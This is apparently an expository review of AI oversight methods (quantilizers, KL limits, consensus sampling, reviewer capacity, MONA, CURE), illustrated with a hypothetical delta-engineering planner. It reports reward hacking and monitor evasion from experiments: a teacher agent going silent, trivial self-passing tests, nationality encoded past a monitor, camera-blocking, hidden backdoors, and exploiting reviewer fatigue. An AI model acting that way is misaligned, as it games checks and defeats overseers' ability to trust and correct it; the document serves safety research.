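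Suppose also that 30 percent of engineers' plans include the dredging and 30 percent include the reservoir, but only one in 10,000 includes both in the same season, because most hydrologists would notice the problem. A screen that looks up each step separately would pass the plan because both steps are common. Multiplying the two frequencies would give an estimate of 9 percent for the combination, 900 times the true figure.

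A quantilizer has the same weakness if the evaluator applies it to single steps, such as the daily gate openings. If the evaluator instead applies it to whole plans with *q* = 0.3, the quantilizer selects the combination at most 0.033 percent of the time. The simulated robot arm discussed earlier also failed through sequences of ordinary actions.

The evaluator should therefore judge whole plans, but this is hard because there are few complete plans to compare a new one with. A plan with 40 steps contains 780 pairs of steps and 9,880 triples. Reviewers could check whether anyone has done both steps of each pair in the same place and season, but they could hardly do this for every triple. It would take less work to list what each step changes physically, such as river flow, salt or groundwater, and examine together all the steps that change the same thing. The dredging and the reservoir would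 both appear under salt, but only if somebody had thought to include salt in the list.

### Familiar causes

A plan has to be familiar in how it works as well as how it reads. Suppose crews have raised the delta's dikes with clay from the river bed for a century, and a new plan repeats the old specification word for word. In the meantime, a smelter has opened upstream, and its waste has settled in the clay. The plan's text looks familiar, as the picture of the poisoned burrito did, but the old dikes were harmless because the clay was clean, and the new ones would be built with contaminated clay.

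A screen that compared documents could also make the opposite mistake and reject a plan for an ordinary dike because the AI described it in a notation that no engineer uses.

Reviewers can avoid both mistakes by asking why earlier projects went well and whether the same conditions still hold. Engineers can usually answer these questions about dikes. They will have more trouble with practices that work for reasons nobody has studied, since they may not know which conditions matter.

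### When the evaluator overrates ordinary plans

Where the evaluator's errors lie affects the quantilizer's performance but not its guarantee. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares two evaluators in a small example with five possible outputs, which we can treat as plans. Evaluator A overrates two rare plans, and evaluator B overrates the most common plan, which is worthless.

| Plan | Probability | True value | Score from A | Score from B |
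|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A random plan has an expected true value of 0.3085. The paper then applies a tightly bounded form of optimization, as a simple stand-in for revising a language model's instructions. The method multiplies each plan's probability by $e^{tf}$, where *f* is −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for plans a to e, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. It adjusts only *t*, which must lie between −2 and 2, to maximize the expected score.

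With evaluator A, the method reaches an expected true value of 0.603, about twice that of a random plan. With evaluator B, the expected score rises to 0.870 while the expected true value falls to 0.042. The method gets this second result by raising the probability of plan a from 50 to 92 percent, without even doubling the probability of any plan.

A quantilizer does very well with evaluator A, but it does even worse than the bounded method with evaluator B. The quantilizer figures below come from the same five plans.

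| Method | Expected true value with A | Expected true value with B |
|---|---|---|
| Random plan | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Bounded method | 0.603 | 0.042 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.2 | 0.793 | 0 |

With evaluator B, no choice of *q* gets the quantilizer above 0.31, so using the evaluator has no real advantage over picking a plan at random. The theorem still holds, but its bound is too loose to help, because the average hidden cost of a random plan is already 0.45 and five times that is more than the whole range of values.

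Staying close to the reference distribution does not help either. In KL divergence, the bounded method moves 1.22 away from the original distribution with evaluator A and only 0.44 with evaluator B, so the smaller move is the one that does the damage. The paper gives a general limit on what such a move can do. Let *G* be the expected overestimate, meaning the expected score minus the expected true value, and let *W* be the difference between the evaluator's largest and smallest errors. Then

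$$|G(P)-G(R)| \;\le\; W\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)}.$$

For evaluator B, *W* is 0.95 and the limit is 0.44. The overestimate actually grows by 0.39, from 0.44 to 0.83. A restriction on distance can control this growth, but more than half of the final overestimate existed before any optimization.

The paper also reports a case from a working system. An AI judge approved 23.1 percent of a model's explanations before a prompt revision and 80.0 percent after it, because the revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's precision in identifying defects did not change. The vocabulary was ordinary, so a screen for strange outputs would have had little to flag.

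People can find errors about ordinary plans by looking at ordinary plans. Ten random draws from the five-plan distribution include plan a with a probability of 99.9 percent, so a careful study of ten proposals would almost certainly expose it. If plan a is a drainage scheme that slowly sinks the land, people can visit twenty old drainage schemes and measure the ground. However, the evidence has to be independent of the judge's bias. *Optimizing the Score* points out that a second judge might reveal a bias that the first judge applies to every case, but new cases scored by the first judge will not. In the delta, measuring the land would be much more informative than giving the same hydrologists twenty more proposals to score.

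This check fails if the harm takes longer to appear than the records go back. It also fails if nobody connects the harm with its cause, for example if everyone blames the sinking land on the rising sea. In either case the engineers do not know the full results of what they did, so the argument that familiar plans are seldom disastrous loses its main support.

### Imitating trusted people with a model

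In practice, the reference distribution will often be a model that has learned to imitate the engineers. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a limit on KL divergence becomes unreliable when the reference is such a model.

Let *R* be the engineers' distribution, *M* the imitator's and *P* the planner's. Training makes KL(*R*‖*M*) small, meaning that the imitator rarely assigns low probability to the engineers' actual choices. The screen makes KL(*P*‖*M*) small. People want KL(*P*‖*R*) to be small, but the other two don't guarantee this. KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, so *P* and *R* can both be close to *M* while KL(*P*‖*R*) is infinite.

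Suppose no engineer would ever propose the organism, but the imitator proposes it once in 1,000 times and otherwise matches the engineers exactly. Then KL(*R*‖*M*) is about 0.001, which is excellent by the usual standard of training. A planner that copies the imitator has a divergence of 0 from it but an infinite divergence from the engineers, because it sometimes proposes the organism and they never do. If the limit on KL(*P*‖*M*) is 7, the planner can propose the organism every time, because that gives a divergence of only log 1,000, or about 6.9.

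The imitator could give this 1 in 1,000 probability even if it was trained properly. If its training data contains 1,000 proposals and none used an organism, the data still doesn't rule out that engineers sometimes propose one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives a 1 in 1,002 chance that the next proposal will use one. So an imitator that accounts for its uncertainty must give some probability to things its subjects would never do, and a planner that searches for high scores can exploit that probability.

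### Why new situations weaken the limit

The paper's main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that predicts as well as any reasoner could from the data. It considers every program that might be producing the engineers' behaviour and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can run it exactly.

Let *E* be an event that has never happened before, such as the sea standing higher than in any recorded year. Let *K* denote the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognizes something, and let *U* be the score. The theorem states that once *E* happens, for any target *v* below the highest achievable expected score, there is a policy that beats *v* and satisfies

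$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) \;<\; K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,h)+d \quad\text{bits}.$$

Here *h* is the probability that the imitator's model assigned to the history so far, and *d* is a constant that covers the code for the search. The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Take any program that the imitator considers a possible description of the engineers. It has a variant that behaves identically until *E* happens and then searches for actions with a high score. The variant is longer by at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum on the right of the formula.
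2. Until *E* happens, the program and its variant make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights. The variants therefore keep at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total belief.
3. After *E*, the imitator gives any series of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio is then at most Δ bits, and so is the divergence.

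This bound does not depend on how the engineers would actually behave. Even if they would never act as the high-scoring policy does, the imitator cannot rule it out, because it has no examples of their behavior after *E*.

More data helps surprisingly little. It only removes simple events from the set of unprecedented ones, so those that remain take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

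The theorem is a concern only if high-scoring policies are harmful, which is the case that worries people who screen plans. It also shows only that such a policy exists within the limit, and a real planner might not find it. The size of Δ matters too. Cohen and colleagues call *d* small, but even a compact search program probably takes hundreds of bits, and a limit of 10 or 20 bits would then exclude the policy that the proof constructs. But developers often penalize divergence per token (a word or part of a word), and these amounts add up. An allowance of 0.01 nats per token, where a nat is about 1.44 bits, comes to 10,000 nats over a million tokens. The total over a whole plan is therefore what matters, for the same reason that steps need to be judged together.

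A quantilizer is less exposed to this problem because it caps every plan separately, not just on average. It still inherits any larger mistake in the imitator, such as the once-in-a-thousand catastrophe considered earlier.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the imitator. After each student reply, a separate model rated how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens.

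Each agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. The researchers built this limit into the agent's network because they found the usual per-token penalty hard to tune. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

The agents learned to stay silent, because an empty message from the teacher tended to get an empty reply, which the rating model scored as neutral, at 0.5. They used much of their budget in the first few messages. Staying silent after that used almost none of it, since a transcript full of empty messages makes another one likely. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies and therefore more reward. With 10 nats, it could not ensure complete silence but still used nearly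 all of its budget trying.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older chatbot model, then compared pairs of transcripts to judge which teacher was better.

| Comparison | Preferred teacher | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral | 84.7% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral | 88.7% |
| The 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | The 10-nat agent | 82.3% |

A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the imitator does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps giving empty replies, so they infer that the agent's behavior differs more from real people's than from the imitator's. That seems likely, but they are guessing about Mixtral's training data rather than measuring it.

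They also doubled the length of the conversations while keeping the total budget the same, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the tighter per-token limit might be expected to make the agents behave more normally.

The experiment supports one part of the theory, that a planner can use little of its budget to steer an imitator into simple behaviour that the people it imitates would not show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test the claim that nearly optimal plans are simple. Silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded in this task. A harmful plan for a delta might take many bits to describe, and a fixed budget would then exclude more of it.

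Learned imitators can also fail by being too confident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) found that neural networks trained on experts' movements often became nearly certain of their predictions in situations the experts had not demonstrated. A KL penalty then pulls the learner towards those poor guesses. In the delta, such an imitator might treat a bad response to a record flood as the only thing an engineer would do.

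### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues recommend a different imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had developed earlier. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human for help.

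Suppose three models of the engineers are plausible.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dikes | 0.600 | 0.5000 | 0.55 | 0.500 |
| River diversion | 0.399 | 0.4999 | 0.45 | 0.399 |
| Organism | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |

The imitator proposes the dikes 50 percent of the time and the diversion 39.9 percent, and it never proposes the organism. It asks for help the remaining 10.1 percent of the time.

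If the correct model of the engineers is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the engineers would. KL(*P*‖*M*) is then at least as large as KL(*P*‖*R*), so limiting the divergence from the imitator also limits the divergence from the engineers. If the correct model is in the set at the start, a cautious enough rule for dropping models will keep it there forever with as high a probability as the designers choose. Requests for help also become rare over time, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum.

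The method has no practical version yet. The exact imitator, like Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the group might leave out an important possibility. If all three models in the table had given the organism 0.001, the imitator would have done so too. The evaluator must also answer the imitator's questions, which are most frequent in new situations, where people know least.

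### Candidates from an untrusted planner

An evaluator might skip the engineers altogether, ask an AI planner for 1,000 proposals and quantilize over those. The reference distribution is then the planner's own, and the guarantee compares the result with a random proposal from the planner. If 5 percent of the planner's proposals are harmful and *q* is 0.01, the bound on the chance of harm is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.01} = 5.$$

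No probability can exceed 1, so this bound excludes nothing. With that *q*, the chance of harm stays below 1 percent only if fewer than one in 10,000 of the planner's proposals are harmful. The evaluator cannot confirm this for plans that humans cannot verify.

The three-plan example shows how much depends on the proportions. Originally the overrated third plan made up 2 percent of proposals and the mediocre second plan 49 percent. Suppose the planner swaps these shares and leaves everything else alone. The top half by score now consists of the third plan's 49 percent and 1 percent from the good first plan. With *q* = 0.5, the quantilizer's expected true value is

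$$0.98\times0.4+0.02\times0.9=0.41,$$

compared with 0.88 before. A random proposal from the new list would be worth 0.65. The evaluator's scores and the selection rule are the same as they were, and every plan on the list is one that the trusted source might have proposed.

The proportions can shift this way without anyone intending it. If developers train a planner on the evaluator's scores, it will learn to propose more of whatever the evaluator overrates. A planner with harmful goals could also shift them deliberately, and the evaluator could not detect this from the list alone. In either case, the remedy is to measure familiarity against a source other than the suspect planner.

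### Consensus sampling

The evaluator may have several planners and believe that most of them are safe without knowing which. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a rule for this case. It needs a number of planners, an assumption that at least *s* of them are safe, and a maximum number of rounds *m*. It also requires that the evaluator can compute the probability each planner gives to any plan, which is possible for ordinary language models. Each round works like this:

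1. Choose one of the planners at random and draw a plan from it.
2. Compute the probability that every planner gives to this plan.
3. Accept the plan with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all of them.

If the rule accepts nothing in *m* rounds, it abstains and returns no plan.

Suppose two of three planners are safe and the third nearly always proposes dikes with a hidden flaw. The evaluator sets *s* = 2.

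| Plan | Safe planner | Safe planner | Hostile planner | Average of two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound dikes | 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.01 | 0.2550 | 69% |
| River diversion | 0.40 | 0.499 | 0.01 | 0.2050 | 68% |
| Flawed dikes | 0 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.0005 | 0.15% |

If the evaluator picked a planner at random and took its plan, it would get the flawed dikes 33 percent of the time. With consensus sampling and five rounds, it gets them 0.10 percent of the time and gets no plan 4.6 percent of the time. The rule rejects the flawed plan because only one planner was likely to propose it, so the evaluator never has to recognize the flaw.

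The chance of returning a harmful plan is guaranteed to be at most *m* times the average chance among the safest *s* planners, whatever people count as harmful. In a single round, the chance of returning any particular plan equals the average of the *s* smallest probabilities that planners assign to it. This cannot exceed the average probability that the safest *s* planners assign to that plan, and running *m* rounds multiplies the chance by at most *m*. In the example, the limit is 5 × 0.05 percent, or 0.25 percent.

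Kalai and colleagues also describe the guarantee as equivalent to having the safe planners write *m* plans and letting the hostile ones only choose among them or make the rule abstain. Five rounds therefore give the hostile planners a choice among six options, or about 2.6 bits of influence. A quantilizer provides the same kind of cap, but this rule doesn't require the evaluator to know which planners to trust.

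Consensus sampling ignores the evaluator's scores, so it does not favor especially good plans. An evaluator could run it many times to build a list of candidates and then quantilize over that list. In the example, flawed dikes would make up 0.11 percent of the list, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would select them at most 1.1 percent of the time. If the same quantilizer drew on the three planners directly and the flawed dikes scored highest, it would select them every time.

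The rule gives up any excellent plan that only one planner can find. Kalai and colleagues accept this because the one brilliant planner might also be the hostile one. They mention a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted when it seemed the most elegant design available. Years later it was found to contain a deliberate backdoor from the National Security Agency.

Kalai and colleagues ran a small test, which they call a sanity check. They used an image model as two ordinary sources and added a third source that hid a made-up card number in its pictures. Viewers could not see the difference. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number, and the share of abstentions fell from 37 percent with one round to zero with four. With only 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12 percent. The hostile source was also easy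 to catch, because it assigned its own pictures a probability of 1 and all others a probability of 0.

### When planners do not overlap

If we average the *s* smallest probabilities that the planners give each plan, and *Z* is the sum of these averages over all plans, the chance of abstention after *m* rounds is exactly $(1-Z)^m$. In the example *Z* is 0.46, because the safe planners mostly propose the same things. When most planners are safe, the chance of abstention depends on the overlap between the safe ones. This overlap is the sum, over all plans, of the lowest probability that any safe planner gives the plan. With three planners, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the rule abstains at most 35 percent of the time with 10 rounds and 0.5 percent with 50. But going from 10 rounds to 50 also makes the limit on harm five times weaker.

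Long documents are the main difficulty, because planners that agree on a design will still word its specification differently. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between language models may shrink exponentially with output length.

They suggest several ways to increase it. Planners overlap more when the answer is short and tightly specified, so the evaluator could ask them to choose among ten outline designs. That would leave the detailed specification unchecked, and it could well contain a flaw in the dikes. Alternatively, the larger models could supply only short hints, and a small model that people trust more could write the plan. The large models could then check the result for errors. This seems more promising for the delta, if the small model can write a competent specification from the hints.

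Nobody can verify the assumed number of safe planners, either. Planners can share mistakes just as evaluators can, and Kalai and colleagues note that some prompts defeat the safety training of many models at once. If two of the three planners had learned the same mistaken formula for how clay settles, a majority would support the flawed dikes and the rule would readily accept them. The risk also builds up over many decisions, as it does with a quantilizer.

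*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often and performs badly when unsafe models collude. It proposes a variant that never abstains. If no candidate passes after the allotted rounds, the variant returns a rejected candidate chosen by a further calculation. The researchers tested both rules 8,000 times in simulation. For the unsafe models, they used distorted copies of the safe models' probabilities. They counted how often the final answer came from a safe model. The last column below gives the remainder, which should be the share from unsafe models.

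| Case | Rule | From a safe model | No answer | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe minority | Variant | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Collusion | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Collusion | Variant | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The researchers present the rise from 20 to 83 percent as a large gain in safety, but they count an abstention as a failure, just like an answer from an unsafe model. After subtracting safe answers and abstentions, the variant returns about twice as many answers from unsafe models as consensus sampling does in both cases. Whether an answer came from an unsafe model is also a rough measure of harm, because an unsafe model can propose sound dikes, and consensus sampling accepts its proposals mainly when other models are also likely to produce them. For a chatbot, an answer that is probably fine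 may be better than none. But an abstention would harm the people of the delta much less than a hidden flaw, because they can keep the dikes they have while they look for a better plan.

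## What to do with a plan that fails the screen

Rejecting a plan need not be final. The people of the delta can keep their dikes while they learn more about the organism, and a plan that fails the screen this year may pass in ten years. Meanwhile, they can have someone examine the plan's unusual steps, approve the plan one step at a time, or collect the evidence it lacks.

### Sending the unusual steps to a person

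Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could mark the unusual steps in a plan and show them to a human. Suppose the organism plan has 40 steps. Most are routine, such as surveying the channels and hiring boats, but three are unusual: engineering the microbe, releasing it, and dredging shipping lanes through silt that has turned to glue. The reviewers can then spend their time on those three.

They still can't tell whether the release is safe, but they can do other useful things. They can ask for a version of the plan without the release, perhaps one that traps silt behind brushwood fences, and see how much of the benefit remains. They can ask whether crews could undo the step, which is often easier to answer than what the step will do. They may also have local knowledge that the AI lacks, for example that shrimp breed on the mudflat where the plan begins. Finally, they can decide what evidence would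 change their minds. If they can do none of this for a step, their approval adds no safety and they should leave the plan rejected. (The imitator that asks for help depends on people in the same way.)

Flagging misses any harm outside the flagged steps. The dredging and the reservoir that together ruined the city's drinking water were each common, so neither would get a flag. An author who means harm also has good reason to put it in a routine step. The reviewers should therefore get the flags from a separate system that also flags unusual combinations of steps.

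### How many flags people can handle

Reviewers have limited time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as

$$V \times L \le C,$$

where *V* is the number of items to review, *L* is the time a proper review of each one takes, and *C* is the reviewers' total time. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 plans with five flags each, and each flag takes six hours. That is 30,000 hours of work. Five reviewers with 1,500 hours each could do a quarter of it in a year, or do all of it badly.

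Naito presents the formula as an uncalibrated hypothesis but cites consistent evidence from patent offices. When promotions left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. If the load grows by 30 percent a year, hiring enough reviewers to double capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore prefers to limit how much material reaches the reviewers. This is easier in the delta than in a patent office, which cannot choose how many applications it receives. The evaluator can flag steps in only the ten best plans, which reduces the work to 300 hours.

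Too many flags can also make people less careful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which needed human approval or had to be blocked outright. An automatic guard sent the riskiest actions to the reviewer and allowed the others. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one fell by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 percent.

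| Reviews before fatigue | Best share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything was worse in each case. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed fatigue, so the percentages do not describe real people. The simulation also suggests how an attacker could exploit fatigue. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that flagged 88 percent of routine actions, a harmful action hidden among 50 routine ones got through 40 percent of the time. When the guard flagged only 26 percent of routine actions, the attacker needed about 100 of them before the harmful one had any chance of getting through.

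*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's load and planting errors as one way to check their work. It also recommends automatically approving low-risk, reversible actions so that reviewers have time for novel or irreversible ones. Under that rule, the delta's reviewers would see the release but not the silt samples.

### Approving one step at a time

Even a careful reviewer may not realize that an early step is preparing a later trick. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to stop an AI from learning such tricks. It is a method for training AI agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

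Suppose developers train an AI on many projects like the delta's. In each project, the AI designs a fish survey and then an organism, and it earns a reward if the survey finds no harm. In ordinary training, that reward also reinforces how the AI designed the survey. The AI can therefore learn to survey places where few fish spawn, even if nobody notices.

With MONA, biologists rate the survey before any organism exists, and the later result has no effect on that rating. A survey that leaves out the spawning grounds looks no better to them than a thorough one, and probably a little worse, so training does not push the AI towards it. This works even if the biologists don't detect the trick, as long as they have no reason to prefer the incomplete survey.

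At step *t*, ordinary training maximizes the sum of all rewards from then on, while MONA maximizes only

$$r^I_t + r^A_t,$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the overseers' estimate of how much the step will help later. The optimization is short-sighted, but the approval is not, so the AI can still learn long plans if people can see where they lead. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a formal model of incentives, that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence anything after the current step.

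### How MONA performed in tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its code did better on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld.

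In another setting, the model summarized loan applications and then used only its summaries to decide who should get a loan. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its choice of words. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality and were about as accurate as they could be without that information.

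The remaining setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Heath checked the published data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) and found that the agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5 percent of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

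These are good tests of the mechanism, but the researchers built the settings to produce cheating. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told the podcast host Filan (2025) that they had hoped for realistic demonstrations but did not achieve them. He also thought the language model that rated the programming tests probably favoured thorough ones, although it was instructed to judge only correctness. That slight preference may explain part of MONA's success. If overseers have no preference between a good survey and a useless one, MONA gives the AI no reason to write the good one.

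### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on results. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues rated each summary by how well a fixed copy of the model decided the loan from it. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the summary again. The delta's biologists would make the same mistake if they rated a survey by how well the organism later did, even if they only simulated the result.

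Overseers can also make this mistake in their heads. Filan argued that MONA is weakest when people correctly predict a good result but do not see the bad means behind it. Suppose the AI proposes paying a contractor for every fish the survey finds. The biologists correctly expect higher counts and approve, without realizing that the contractor will release farmed fish the night before the survey. Lindner agreed that this is a central problem in designing the approval and said he had no general answer.

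Approval also takes a lot of expert time, so developers would like a model to provide it. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with a simple learned model. The best agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. This result is weak evidence either way because Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails at the task also has few opportunities to cheat.

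### What MONA costs and where it stops helping

An AI trained with MONA will not learn a good strategy if its overseers cannot see the point of it. Farquhar and colleagues doubt, for example, that such an AI would have found Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Filan was less sure, because commentators at the time found the move odd but took it seriously. Lindner said he often recognizes good research proposals that he could not have written, so an AI could become much better than its overseers and still have their approval. Nobody has measured how much performance is lost this way in a realistic task.

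Lindner also declined to rank MONA against quantilizers, since each can trade performance for safety and nobody has compared them in practice. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm. They advised developers to improve monitoring first.

MONA does not protect against one-step tricks, and releasing the organism is one step. The delta's experts might approve the release in advance and be wrong about the fish. Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the AI cannot cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people cannot recover from. Releasing a microbe that reproduces would not meet that standard, however small the first batch. Approval in steps is therefore useful for work before a release, such as the fish survey.

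MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. If the AI has some other reason to ruin the fisheries, it may still look for steps that the biologists will approve and that help it do so later.

### Collecting data where it is missing

Stepwise approval avoids learning from results that people did not foresee. Another approach is to collect results only where they are needed. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called CURE (certify, upweight, rollout, explore) for robots that plan with a world model that makes its predictions as videos.

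CURE first checks whether the data justify the choice. For an action *a* and an alternative *b*, the check has this form:

$$\text{certificate} = (\hat u_a - \hat u_b) - \hat\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{s_a}+\frac{1}{s_b}}.$$

Here $\hat u$ is an action's predicted value, $\hat\varepsilon$ is the model's typical error in comparing actions, and $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the shares of the data in which someone took each action. This is the simplest case, with two actions and a planner that always picks *a*. CURE accepts the choice if the certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every alternative that the data cover.

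In the delta, the organism scores 40 points higher than the dikes. Suppose the typical error is 5 points. If 5 percent of past projects had used such an organism and 95 percent had used dikes, the deduction would be 23 points and the certificate would be 17, so the organism would pass CURE's check. If only 0.5 percent had used one, the deduction would be 71 points and the certificate would be −31, so the organism would fail. If no past project had used one, no certificate would be possible. The deduction works like the penalty in a pessimistic score, but with CURE a failed check is also a reason to collect data.

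Kim and colleagues measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best available action and 1 is the average result of a random one. In a simulated version of Language-Table, where a robot arm pushes a block towards a target, 22 percent of decisions were certified. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When the researchers instead selected the 22 percent of decisions with the best forecast video quality, those decisions were worse than the rest, with a regret of 0.49 compared with 0.26.

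The certificate works partly by distinguishing good training data from bad. The rank correlation between certificate and regret was −0.67 across all decisions, but −0.40 among decisions made with the same trained model. A team in the delta would have only one set of data, so the weaker correlation is the relevant one, though it is still useful.

If the check fails because an action is too rare in the data, CURE calculates how many more trials that action needs. With 10 possible actions and a typical setting, each action might need to make up at least 2 percent of the data, so an action with 3 trials out of 1,000 would be 17 short. The robot runs the missing trials, and the researchers retrain the model.

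Kim and colleagues tested this on Language-Table, using data in which only 0.5 percent of the clips showed anything except the robot's default action. Adding 300 clips of the missing actions reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while adding 300 clips of the robot's usual behaviour reduced it only to 0.38. Collecting clips where the model was most uncertain also reduced it only to 0.38, so the model's uncertainty was a poor guide to which clips to collect. Spreading the clips evenly over all actions worked almost as well as CURE, reducing regret to 0.31, because nearly every action was missing.

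The researchers also compared CURE with pessimistic rules given the same data. The best rule used ten world models and ranked actions by a cautious estimate of their value. The table gives average regret over four tasks.

| Share of unusual actions in the data | Best pessimistic rule | CURE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.428 | 0.385 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.236 | 0.178 | 25% |
| 25% | 0.127 | 0.107 | 16% |

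These are moderate gains, and CURE achieved them with one world model instead of ten. For the organism, however, CURE would only indicate that somebody has to try it. Its rule for collecting data ignores how bad the outcome of a trial could be, which is reasonable when the worst result is a block in the wrong place. The certificate also covers only errors in predicting whatever the evaluator chose to measure, so it misses the same things a regret table does.

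### What a reversible pilot is worth

A reversible pilot would need a different organism. Suppose the AI designs another strain that dies unless crews supply a nutrient. The crews could test it for five years in a lagoon cut off from the river by a temporary dike. If something went wrong, they could stop supplying the nutrient and drain the lagoon.

A pilot is worth its cost only if the result could change the decision. As before, the organism is worth 40 billion dollars more than the dikes over fifty years if it works, and 400 billion less if it fails. If the organism has a 20 percent chance of failing, the dikes are the better choice without a pilot.

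Now suppose the pilot costs 1 billion dollars. It also uses up five of the fifty years, which reduces the possible gain from 40 to 36 billion. It detects 90 percent of failures and wrongly raises the alarm for 10 percent of safe organisms. A safe organism then passes with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and a harmful one with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If people release the organism only after it passes, the expected gain over the dikes is

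$$0.72\times36 - 0.02\times400 - 1 \approx 17 \text{ billion dollars}.$$

That gain depends heavily on how many failures the pilot detects.

| Failures detected | Chance of failure after a pass | Value of the pilot (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.3% | 24.1 |
| 90% | 2.7% | 16.9 |
| 70% | 7.7% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 12.2% | −1.0 |

The pilot is worth its cost only if it detects about 69 percent or more of failures. If it detects 50 percent, people should keep the dikes even after the plan passes, so the pilot wastes a billion dollars.

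A pilot that detects 90 percent of failures leaves the delta 1.2 billion worse off than an immediate release if the chance of failure is 2 percent, but 17 billion better off if the chance is 20 percent. An evaluator who can't tell which chance is right therefore has a good reason to run the pilot.

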